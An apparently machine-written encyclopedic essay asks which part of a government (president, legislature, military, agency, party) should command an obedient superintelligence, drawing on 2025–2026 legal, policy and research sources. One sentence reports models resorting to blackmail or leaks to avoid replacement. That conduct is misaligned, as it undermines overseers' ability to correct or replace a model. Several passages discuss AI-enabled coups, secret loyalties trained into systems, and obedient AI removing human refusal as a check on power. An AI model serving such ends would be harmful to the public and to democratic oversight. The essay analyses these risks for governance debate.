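# National government command of a superintelligence and which branch should hold it

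## What it means for a government to command a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system, or many copies of one, that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field, including strategy, research and persuasion. No government commands one today. If a national government ever did, some person or body inside it would give the orders, and there is no agreement on who that should be. The candidates are the head of government, the legislature, the armed forces, an independent agency, a ruling party, and several branches acting together. Constitutions have always had to settle who directs the state's officials and soldiers. A superintelligence could do most of their work, and would do it for whoever had the authority to instruct it.

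### Superintelligence, obedience and command

Writers define superintelligence differently. *Hyper intelligence*, an overview page from the engineering association IEEE, gives the widely cited definition of a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The essay *Keep the Future Human* sets a higher standard, which is ability beyond what a large group of top experts could manage together. The lower standard is enough for questions of government, because the number of AI systems matters as well as their ability. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how many copies of a human-level system one company could run in 2030. It puts the company's computing power at about 10^23 operations per second and the human brain's at between 10^13 and 10^17. Dividing gives between a million and ten billion copies, provided that AI gets as much out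 of each operation as a brain does. The range is very wide because the brain figure is rough, but even a million copies working around the clock would be a larger staff than most national governments have.

An obedient superintelligence carries out the orders of its recognised commander. Nobody has shown that such obedience can be achieved. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) quotes a 2025 finding by the AI company Anthropic that models from all developers, in at least some cases, resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

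Even if a superintelligence obeys orders, the political question of who should command it remains. In one respect the question becomes more pressing, because a disobedient machine endangers everyone, including the president, while an obedient one endangers only the people its commander is willing to harm. Davidson and colleagues treat the risk of a coup as present whether or not engineers learn to align AI with a chosen goal, since that goal might be the wishes of one person. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, by the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), argues that a model can be well aligned relative to one party and badly misaligned relative to another, so "aligned" means little unless someone specifies with whom. Calling a superintelligence "obedient" likewise means little without saying whom it obeys.

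The word "recognised" also matters, because somebody has to build in the answer to whose orders count, and they may do it badly. Davidson and colleagues imagine a government that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. Those robots would look perfectly obedient on an ordinary day, but they might well follow an illegal order from the head of state.

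Command is the authority to give the system orders it will follow. It is easily confused with ownership, regulation and oversight. Suppose a country's science ministry owns a superintelligence, parliament regulates it by banning certain uses, and an audit office oversees it by reading the records of what it has done. If the system acts only on instructions that carry the president's credentials, the president commands it. A minister who wants it to design a vaccine has to ask the president. A minister who objects to one of the president's orders might be able to cut the power, which would also stop the vaccine work, but cannot issue a different order. Proposals for nationalization deal mostly with who owns and controls the companies, so a government that carried one out would still have to decide who gives the instructions.

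### The principal-agent problem

When one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it, the agent usually has aims of its own and knows more about the work than the principal does. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Shareholders face it with managers, and citizens face it with the politicians they elect. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the idea to AI and explains that the problem is hard to solve because a principal who checked every step would lose the benefit of delegating.

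The information gap takes several forms. An employer cannot fully judge a candidate's abilities before hiring (economists call this adverse selection) and cannot watch everything the employee does afterwards (moral hazard). LaCroix adds non-verifiability, in which the parties can see what happened but cannot prove it to an outsider such as a court. LaCroix also reports a result from economic theory that conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. When both sides have full information, a principal can in theory write a contract that makes even a selfish agent behave, but an agent who wants exactly what the principal wants can still do the wrong thing if information is poor.

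Kolt quotes the Restatement of Agency, the standard summary of American agency law, which explains that a principal's control is always incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". An obedient superintelligence comes close to executing commands perfectly, though not mindlessly. By assumption, it has no career to protect and no private agenda that affects what it does. This removes the agent's own aims, one of the two ingredients of the classic principal-agent problem.

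The information gap is smaller for the commander, but it remains. A commander can order an honest account of what the system did and will get one, but has to know what to ask and may not understand the answer. Orders can also be incomplete. Kolt cites a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: people leave something they care about out of an objective, and a capable system then pushes it to an extreme in pursuit of the rest. A stricter reading of "obedient" would have the system work out what the commander meant, which would prevent many such accidents but would not help people whose wishes the commander does not share.

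Those people are most of the country, and the commander is supposed to work for them. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman, 2003) traces four stages of delegation in 17 West European countries: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from the cabinet to individual ministers, and from ministers to civil servants. A superintelligence would take over work at the bottom of that chain. Everyone further up would still be human, with ambitions, loyalties and an interest in the next election, and anyone who holds delegated power may misuse it.

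Without civil servants and soldiers who have aims of their own, a minister no longer has to contend with officials who stall, pad budgets or quietly pursue their own policies. But officials with independent aims can also refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues call human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and cite soldiers who would not assist in coups. Replacing such people with systems that show what they call singular loyalty, meaning obedience to one person or small group, would remove that check. Assuming obedience therefore more or less solves the principal-agent problem between the commander and the machine, but makes the problem between the public and the commander harder.

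### Three kinds of state

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) divides government into politics (who decides and who chooses the deciders) and administration (the choices and actions that follow). It warns that the two are hard to separate, and with a superintelligence they would be even harder to separate, because a system that carries out a broad order settles many smaller questions along the way. Command belongs to politics, which states arrange in different ways.

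In a presidential state such as the United States, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, each for a fixed term. The president heads the executive and commands the armed forces. The legislature makes the laws and approves spending, and can remove a president only by impeachment, which is slow and rarely succeeds. In a parliamentary state such as Britain, voters choose the parliament, and the prime minister and cabinet govern for as long as a majority there supports them. A prime minister therefore tends to dominate the legislature but can lose office after a single vote. Courts in both systems can rule that the executive has broken the law. In a one-party state such as China, the party selects the people who run the government, the legislature, the courts and the army, and its leaders direct all of them. None of these institutions has an independent source of power that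 would let it refuse the party.

In any of these states, a leader may try to escape the arrangement. A self-coup is a sudden, illegal extension of power in which a leader who holds office lawfully takes part directly, as when President Alberto Fujimori of Peru shut down the Congress in 1992. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counts 147 verified cases worldwide between 1950 and 2022, about two a year. It separates them from ordinary coups, in which someone else removes the leader, and from gradual takeovers, in which an incumbent weakens courts and elections over years. Existing datasets differ considerably in which events they include, so the total depends on the definition. Self-coups matter for the choice of commander because some candidates already hold the office from which leaders launch them.

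### One order and its possible commanders

An example helps distinguish the candidates. Suppose unidentified hackers have shut down the computers of a country's largest ports, and the commander tells the superintelligence, "Find and disable the network behind this cyberattack."

Governments already give orders like this one to human staff. Chesney's *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* describes how US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, around the 2018 midterm elections. In August 2026, President Trump told a federal coordination centre to set up a programme of cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations, with one director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities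 to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. Private companies may take part under federal direction. The programme may not target groups that belong to a foreign government, according to The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad*.

If the hackers turn out to work for Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, different American rules apply. Chesney explains that under a 2018 statute Cyber Command may strike back in foreign networks once the president and the defense secretary, or their stand-ins, determine that one of those four countries is waging an active and systematic campaign of cyberattacks. Congress does not vote on the operation, but the U.S. Code requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation. That duty covers actions against countries and foreign terrorist organisations,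 so an operation against an ordinary criminal gang would fall outside it. The statute also exempts covert action, which presidents report to Congress under separate rules. In Britain ministers decide, and the BBC's *UK's National Cyber Force comes out of the shadows* reports an agreement that the foreign secretary and the defence secretary would each have a role in signing off different types of operation.

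The law that applies therefore depends on who the hackers are, and in the example the superintelligence identifies them. Whoever receives its findings first is in a good position to choose the legal route. The superintelligence may also discover complications, for example that the hackers' network shares its servers with a hospital in a neutral country. Who then decides whether to change the order or cancel it depends on who commands the system. The table assumes that the system takes orders only from the commander and that the rest of the constitution stays roughly as it is.

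| Commander | Who gives the order | Who can amend it | Who can stop it | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | The president or prime minister, or a minister acting for them | The same person | The same person; the legislature only by passing a law, cutting funds or removing the leader | Whoever the leader tells, plus any committee with a legal right to notice |
| Legislature | A majority, or a committee acting for it | A further vote | A further vote | Members or the committee, usually including the opposition, before the operation starts |
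| Armed forces | A senior officer under standing instructions | Officers higher in the chain of command | Those officers, or civilian leaders if the officers comply | The chain of command first, then ministers and committees |
| Independent agency | The agency's board | The board | The board, or a court if the order exceeds the agency's powers | Board and staff; ministers and legislators through reports |
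| Ruling party | The party leader or its top committee | The same leadership | The same leadership | Those whom the leadership chooses to inform |
| Several branches together | No one alone; each required branch must consent | The same branches, jointly | Any one of them, if the rules give each a veto | Every branch whose consent the order needs |

Time matters more in the last three columns than it would with human staff. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a system thinking ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, would do a month of human thinking in a day, and one thinking a hundred times as fast would do 300 days' worth. At those speeds, each copy would do between two and twenty months of work in the 48 hours that the defense secretary has to notify Congress. Finding the hackers might still take a while, because the system would have to wait for networks to respond and no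 computer can reach some of the evidence. But a committee that first hears of the order two days after the operation would be too late to change the commander's decision and could only review it.

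## Whether a state should command a superintelligence at all

Choosing which part of government should command a superintelligence assumes that the state should command it at all. If a government doesn't command an obedient system, whoever built or bought it will, and at present that would mean one of a handful of American and Chinese companies. Opponents of state command therefore have to prefer one or more private commanders, or argue that nobody should build the system.

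### The case for state command

Few of the people who want the state in charge say who in the government would give the orders.

The best-known argument is a forecast in "The Project", a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work). He thought the federal government would then commit fully, because no start-up could handle something so important to national defence. He expected the companies to work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and Congress to be involved because of the cost and to provide checks and balances. He also wanted a proper chain of command, which in the American armed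 forces ends at the president.

As of December 2026, the first half of the forecast looks accurate. Senators have used the word "nationalization" in legislative texts, and the defense secretary has threatened an AI company with compulsory powers. But there is no Project, and the leading companies are still separate, private competitors. Aschenbrenner expected the programme itself by 2027 or 2028, so the second half is not yet wrong.

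The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, argued from rivalry with China. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). Congress would supply the money, the executive branch would sign the contracts, and the defense secretary would give AI projects a "DX rating", as eWeek reported, which moves a project's orders to the front of its suppliers' queues. These powers would fund and speed up development, but they don't settle who would instruct the system once it worked. The Manhattan Project offers little guidance on that question, because a bomb requires only a decision about whether to use it, while a superintelligence would take orders continually and on every subject.

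Two legislative texts treat nationalization as a last resort. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer would have to give the Energy Department whatever the secretary requested, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would test the models and draw up options for Congress, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office released in March 2026 repeats the clause word for word.

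Both texts define superintelligence partly by a capacity to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. The nationalization they describe is therefore a way to prevent or contain a dangerous machine and, unsurprisingly, neither names anyone to give it orders. The energy secretary would advise, and Congress would decide about ownership.

The argument on the left is that private owners should not have this much power over a country. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls it "a sovereignty question" and wants the state to take the AI companies without paying their owners. The piece follows up on a column from October 2026 that some readers had taken for a bailout plan, one of whom pointed to the huge sums France paid to industry for its nationalizations in the 1980s. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in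 the same newsletter, Forever Wars, sketches a mechanism in which a president would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on military supply, and the armed forces would take operational control of the data centres.

Ackerman admits to having no full programme, so by default the commander would be the president, or a general acting for the president. The essay also suggests packing the Supreme Court, or threatening to, to keep the judges from blocking the plan. The purpose is to defend democracy against an oligarchy, but a president who was free of the courts and controlled the data centres would be a greater danger to democracy than most company owners. The next president would inherit both advantages.

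Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) make a milder proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They favour nationalization only if the companies fail commercially, which they think quite possible because a new model loses its value within months, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind. The state would then turn the companies' research arms into public agencies, like the national laboratories, and run their data centres like water or power utilities, under local or regional ownership. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

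Congress would supervise these agencies, but the proposal does not specify who would command them. Most of America's national laboratories belong to the Energy Department, whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss. On that model, "democratic control" would be exercised through the White House unless Congress wrote the law differently. Separating the research from the data centres would mean that whoever directed the model needed somebody else's computers to run it, a merit that Schneier and Sanders do not mention. They did not design the proposal for a superintelligence, though, and they regard the pursuit of AGI as fanciful and anti-social.

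### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI companies. He argues that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, which would hurt innovation, and that companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run the board that regulated American airlines, found the board so close to the airlines that he helped to abolish it. More recently, the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer also worries that a government with a stake in AI companies could put pressure on them over their models' output, much as the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage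 of the Iran war.

The point about innovation concerns commercial AI, and it is weaker when applied to a system that can do research better than any company's staff. It may still partly hold, since even a brilliant planner has to find out what people want. The point about politics gets stronger, because an official who wants a steel plant to stay open has to pressure its managers, but an obedient superintelligence would comply without pressure.

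Thierer would deal with AI's harms through broad-based taxes and general regulation, which work only if the state can still enforce its laws against the company it is regulating. Aschenbrenner's side doubts that it could once a company had a superintelligence, and this is probably the real disagreement between them. Thierer assumes that government is a more dangerous commander than a company. That is plausible for a company that sells chatbots and is overseen by courts and police, but he does not give the argument needed to extend it to a company whose system could outwit them.

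Other opponents want nobody to command a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that its builders could not control it. That reason does not apply if the system obeys, but a political one remains: a machine that can make its commander impossible to challenge is too great a temptation to keep around, whoever holds it first.

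Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, but he also wants to ban superintelligence. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that his bill of 23 September would prohibit it permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The two plans are consistent if public ownership is partly a way to stop the companies from building superintelligence. But a cabinet department answers to the president, so the ban would last only as long as presidents chose to enforce it. It also would not bind other countries.

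### One Western project or several

If Western governments do get involved, they could merge the companies' work into one centralised project or leave several running. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, compares the two options on racing, security and concentration of power.

Merging rival companies ought to reduce their incentive to neglect safety in order to get ahead, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain to be modest. Regulation could restrain several companies too, teams inside one project might race each other, and competitors have some reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Pooling the West's computing power might also speed up American development, and a longer lead over China would let the United States slow down later, when the systems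 became dangerous. But China might centralise in response, and do it more efficiently, while the merged project could get stuck in bureaucracy. Politicians who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it hard to announce a pause.

It is also unclear whether merging the projects would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would attack it earlier and harder, and if it grew large enough it might have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the separate companies did. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging would do more to protect the weights from minor thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the motive to persist. If the system was built to obey, a thief who also managed to change whose orders the stolen copy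 recognised would become a second commander.

The government's protection may not be very good, either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes the Blackburn draft partly because it would send model weights to the Energy Department, which suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the Kansas City plant that makes roughly 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. A secret AI programme would presumably have better defences than an office network, but the Kansas City plant was breached despite its importance.

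Davidson and Hadshar are much less torn about concentration of power, which they think a single project would make worse. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct, including any secret loyalty trained into its systems. It would have no commercial need to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind it. It would also be closer to the government, since several projects would have to share the president's attention. Designers could add checks and balances and let outside companies sell access to the models, but a government can reverse such policies more easily than it can abolish a competitor that is fighting to survive. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power.

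Their best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralising would be bad on balance. If we assume the superintelligence obeys, that confidence should rise somewhat. Much of the worry about racing is that haste makes AI more likely to escape human control, and the assumption removes that danger but not the danger of a coup.

The number of superintelligence projects can differ from the number of people or institutions that command them. If five companies each sign a contract that gives the president the last word, the president commands all five projects. If a single laboratory's system acts only when the president and a legislative committee agree, command of that one project is divided. Competing companies protect the public from a concentration of power only to the extent that they can refuse the government, and a government can gradually weaken that ability without buying shares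 in them.

### Soft nationalization

Soft nationalization is state control through contracts, licences, equity stakes, security rules and access rights, without full ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects American control to grow this way in stages. First, companies would report on their large computing clusters and share safety test results with the government, as President Biden's 2023 executive order required. The government would then gain a say over who may use a model's most dangerous abilities and whether the company may release the weights. Next, companies would build classified versions in secure facilities, get priority for chips and power, and let officials direct some of their computing capacity. Seizing a company outright would become a serious option only if the government found these measures inadequate, or after a crisis.

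The visibility stage gives a government oversight, and the conditional permission stage gives it regulatory power. Command begins to shift to the government at the integration stage, because an official who decides what the machines work on is giving them orders, whoever owns them. A government could therefore acquire command well before ownership, without a vote or an announcement.

The Cairo Review lists events that could speed the move toward government control: a model that its own maker considers too capable to release safely to the public, a sudden advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on commercial models, or a Chinese breakthrough. It predicts that the United States will avoid a takeover for as long as it can, because ownership would raise awkward questions about compensation, liability and the constitution, and the government can get most of what it wants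 by treating AI companies like defence contractors.

The Chinese state has less need to take over AI labs because it already has more ways to control them. It can register and review models, allocate computing power, buy selectively and pass instructions through party channels, a combination that the Cairo Review calls state steering. Official policy on military AI reserves final authority for the state without requiring every leading lab to become a state enterprise. Beijing has held back from nationalizing labs because it fears that a nationalized lab might lose its best researchers and slow down. Private ownership is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese company could refuse an order, and weaker than it would be in America.

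A parliamentary government has a shorter route than either. A cabinet with a secure majority can take an AI company into public ownership by passing an act, and the ministers who proposed it would then run the company.

### Who acted in 2026

In each of the American disputes of 2026 the executive branch moved first, and it was not always clear on what authority.

Early in the year, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over limits on the use of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified work on the condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would accept no restrictions from a supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, and the department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets agencies exclude suppliers they consider a security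 danger. Congress had written the laws that authorize this designation but took no part in applying them to Anthropic.

Courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

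The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A builder that can still alter a model after delivery could act as a second commander, so a government that wants its orders obeyed has good reason to remove it. Anthropic was also the only party in this dispute that had tried to put surveillance of Americans off limits.

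President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models in June, after the White House pulled back an earlier version in late May. According to the Cairo Review, the order rejects licensing of new models and creates a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government 30 days of access before release for classified testing. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but generally needs a statute to compel a private company, which may be one reason the arrangement is voluntary. Several AI executives reportedly believe officials expect early access anyway.

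A dispute over Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tested this arrangement. The government believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards and had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to it. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Officials from the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were probably involved, but the Cairo Review finds it unclear who had the authority to decide. It describes cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a procedure.

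Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him calling the idea "a beautiful thing". His administration has already acquired stakes in over 20 companies since 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026). One is a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which Trump obtained through CHIPS Act funding and, in the words of the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, "unilaterally". Congress had approved the money, but the president decided to convert it into shares.

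Bernie Sanders wants Congress to decide. The bill he introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (Reason, 2026) argues that the tax would violate the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026).

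Owning shares would not by itself give the government command, because shareholders elect directors, directors choose a chief executive, and the chief executive decides whose instructions the system follows. But with half the votes, the government could determine the outcome at each step. The important clause in any such law would therefore be the one that specifies who casts the public's votes. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, which claims credit for the idea behind the bill, argues that the public should have "a voice inside" the companies, but a president who cast the public's votes would have far more power than that phrase suggests.

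While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the government before anyone else. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's eavesdropping and code-breaking service, had asked both companies to pause such research and to confine further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December, announced no pause but said that they had restricted access to the findings. The agency needed no statute to make its request, and the companies could decline it, whereas a government laboratory would have had to stop if its superiors had told it to.

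## Command by a president or prime minister

Staff in a government laboratory work under a chain of command that, in most democracies, ends with a president or prime minister. If nobody deliberately chooses who commands a state-run superintelligence, it will therefore most likely be the head of government. There are also arguments for choosing the head of government deliberately, and the best known predates the American presidency.

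### Hamilton's argument

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* (1788) that one person should be in charge of the executive branch. The essay was one of a series that he and two allies wrote for newspapers to win support for the proposed US Constitution. In almost every state at the time, the governor could act only with the consent of a council, and some people wanted a council for the president too.

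Hamilton starts from the premise that a government which carries out its decisions badly is a bad government, however good it is in theory. He argues that one person decides faster than a group, acts more vigorously and keeps secrets better. People who share an office also quarrel, often because they dislike plans they had no part in making. Hamilton accepts that quarrels do some good in a legislature, where delay can restrain a majority and opponents have to give way once a law passes. But in an executive, colleagues can keep obstructing a decision at every stage of carrying it out.

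Hamilton answers the objection that one ruler is dangerous by arguing that a small council is worse. A dozen people can easily conspire, they have more influence together than any of them has alone, and the public watches one person more closely than twelve. He thinks a group protects liberty only when it has too many members to conspire easily. Council members can also hide their mistakes more easily than a single ruler can. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and when they made scandalous appointments, each blamed the other.

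Much of this applies to a superintelligence. A divided committee might give it vague or contradictory orders, and an obedient system would try to carry them out. The point about secrecy is weaker than it was, because the system would not leak its orders, although each extra person who knew them still might.

A single commander can decide faster than a committee, which is an advantage when a decision can wait for a human but not for a meeting. It doesn't help when the decision can't wait for a human at all. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) imagines a foreign military AI probing the American power grid at 3:47 in the morning. The US military's own AI picks a counterattack under authority that officials granted in advance, and finishes it three minutes after the probe. The president learns of it at breakfast. In an exchange that fast, the number of commanders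 makes no difference, because the response depends on standing instructions that a committee could have written the month before.

Hamilton's distinction between the branches is also partly an argument against executive command. When a superintelligence settled smaller questions for itself, some of its answers would work like laws. For those questions, his reasoning favours the slow and quarrelsome legislature.

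### The president and the whole nation

Another argument is that American constitutional law already gives the president this command. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces, and a system that can plan a war looks like part of them. Trump's national security memorandum on AI, signed on 5 June 2026, takes this approach. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". The memo also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

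A superintelligence could audit taxes and decide asylum claims as well as serve the military, and being commander in chief does not give a president power over everything useful in a war. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War.

Unitary executive theory, which covers a superintelligence's civilian work, holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does because the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to "a President". In *A President Unbound*, a critical essay, Berkeley law school dean Chemerinsky (2026) traces the theory to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including John Roberts and Samuel Alito. Both were in the six-justice majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that presidents may dismiss the heads of agencies such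 as the Federal Trade Commission at will.

Roberts's opinion quotes Hamilton on the way that shared power conceals faults. It reasons that officials answer to the president and the president answers to the people, so that when someone uses power badly, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". In earlier cases the court stressed that only the president and vice president win election by the entire nation. The argument can be set out in steps:

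1. Somebody should answer to the whole public for how the government carries out the law.
2. Only the president is the choice of the whole public.
3. Nobody can fairly answer for what they do not control.
4. So the president should control all of it, including any machine that does the work.

Rozenshtein calls this "not actually a good argument", and the second step does look weak. Presidents win through the Electoral College, and the winners in 2000 and 2016 lost the popular vote. Congress as a whole also represents the whole nation, including people who voted for the losing presidential candidate. Voters also can't vote out a president in a second term, because the Constitution has barred third terms since 1951.

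Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but raised a different worry. Congress has given regulatory agencies the power to write binding rules and judge cases, and presidents now control those powers along with the rest. He wants to return those powers to Congress and the courts. If a superintelligence arrived before then, a president who commanded it could have it write the rules, enforce them and decide many of the disputes.

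### Three million employees

Even if the theory is right, no president has been able to put it into practice. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, counts nearly three million employees and 400 agencies. He thinks even a president who loves detail can handle only 20 or perhaps 30 major issues. Employees stall, misread their instructions, or never find out what the president wants. Truman predicted that Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen.

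The power to dismiss people does not fully solve this. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) describes how the heads of the Treasury and the tax service refused to audit the people on President Nixon's enemies list. Nixon could have fired them both, but they believed they had their own duty to the law.

Rozenshtein's lecture describes five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four of them extend what a president can do, by way of emergencies, automated law enforcement, propaganda and secret military systems. The fifth gives the president control over the executive branch itself, and it works roughly like this:

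1. **Monitoring.** Software reads employees' emails and memos and looks for disloyalty or dissent. Rozenshtein's precedent is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team known as DOGE, which set up Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to its emails in 2025. In a later interview he was more cautious and said he did not know how far DOGE got.
2. **Training.** Engineers train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it can predict what the president would want. Rozenshtein calls it "TrumpGPT".
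3. **Clearance.** Employees have to run their decisions past the model before acting on them.
4. **Extension.** The model produces presidential opinions on matters the president has never thought about, such as a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food.
5. **Correction.** White House staff show the president a sample of recent decisions, and the president's reactions go back into the model.

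Nobody at the bottom of the hierarchy can then claim not to know what the president wants. The other four mechanisms also become stronger, because the president can use emergency powers or enforce a law through every agency at once.

The interviewer, former senior Justice Department lawyer Jack Goldsmith, doubted in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a president's preferences are stable enough for a model to learn. His example was a September 2025 attack near Venezuela in which the American military struck a suspected drug boat twice. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it, so long as it brought no bad publicity. If someone who studies the presidency can't tell which answer is right, a model trained on Trump's speeches might not do any better.

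Rozenshtein replied that the model only has to predict the president better than the present staff do, and that it would be most useful on obscure decisions, where no political appointee is trying to please the president anyway. That seems right for asylum scores or import fees. Goldsmith also worried about losing deliberation, because officials who argue with each other turn up facts the president did not know. A sensible president might therefore want several models, each trained on an expert the president trusts. Rozenshtein agreed, but thought this would still strengthen presidential control.

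### Information flowing up

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. He expects the larger change to come from a single model in the Oval Office that gathers information from the whole government and advises the president. Specialised agents, perhaps one for each department, would draw on classified and public data and report to a hub that the president consults. During the Cuban missile crisis, such a model might have corrected the CIA's estimate of Soviet troops on the island, which was far too low, and then advised Kennedy directly.

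Few rules on government AI would bind this model, because most come from executive orders and agency directives that a president need not follow. The Fourth Amendment would still limit surveillance of Americans, the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep the president's questions and the model's answers, and Congress could attach conditions to its funding. DiNapoli also asks whether a president who simply accepted the model's advice would be giving up a duty that the Constitution assigns to the president alone. Government lawyers have concluded, for example, that only the president may decide whether to sign a bill. The temptation to defer to the model seems real, since 44 percent of senior executives in a survey by the software company SAP said they would override a decision they had already planned because of what an AI told them.

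### What a superintelligence would change

Rozenshtein bases his argument on existing tools and says his mechanisms do not need a superintelligence. The AI model he describes mostly checks work done by people, who can still leak a memo or stall, while a superintelligence could do the work itself.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) considers AI agents that can do any computer-based job as well as a human expert and that obey the president perfectly. Human officials have some legal protection if they refuse an unlawful order, and they risk prosecution under the next president if they obey one. Neither would influence an AI built to obey. The public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect officials to give their most controversial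 work to AI because human staff might expose it.

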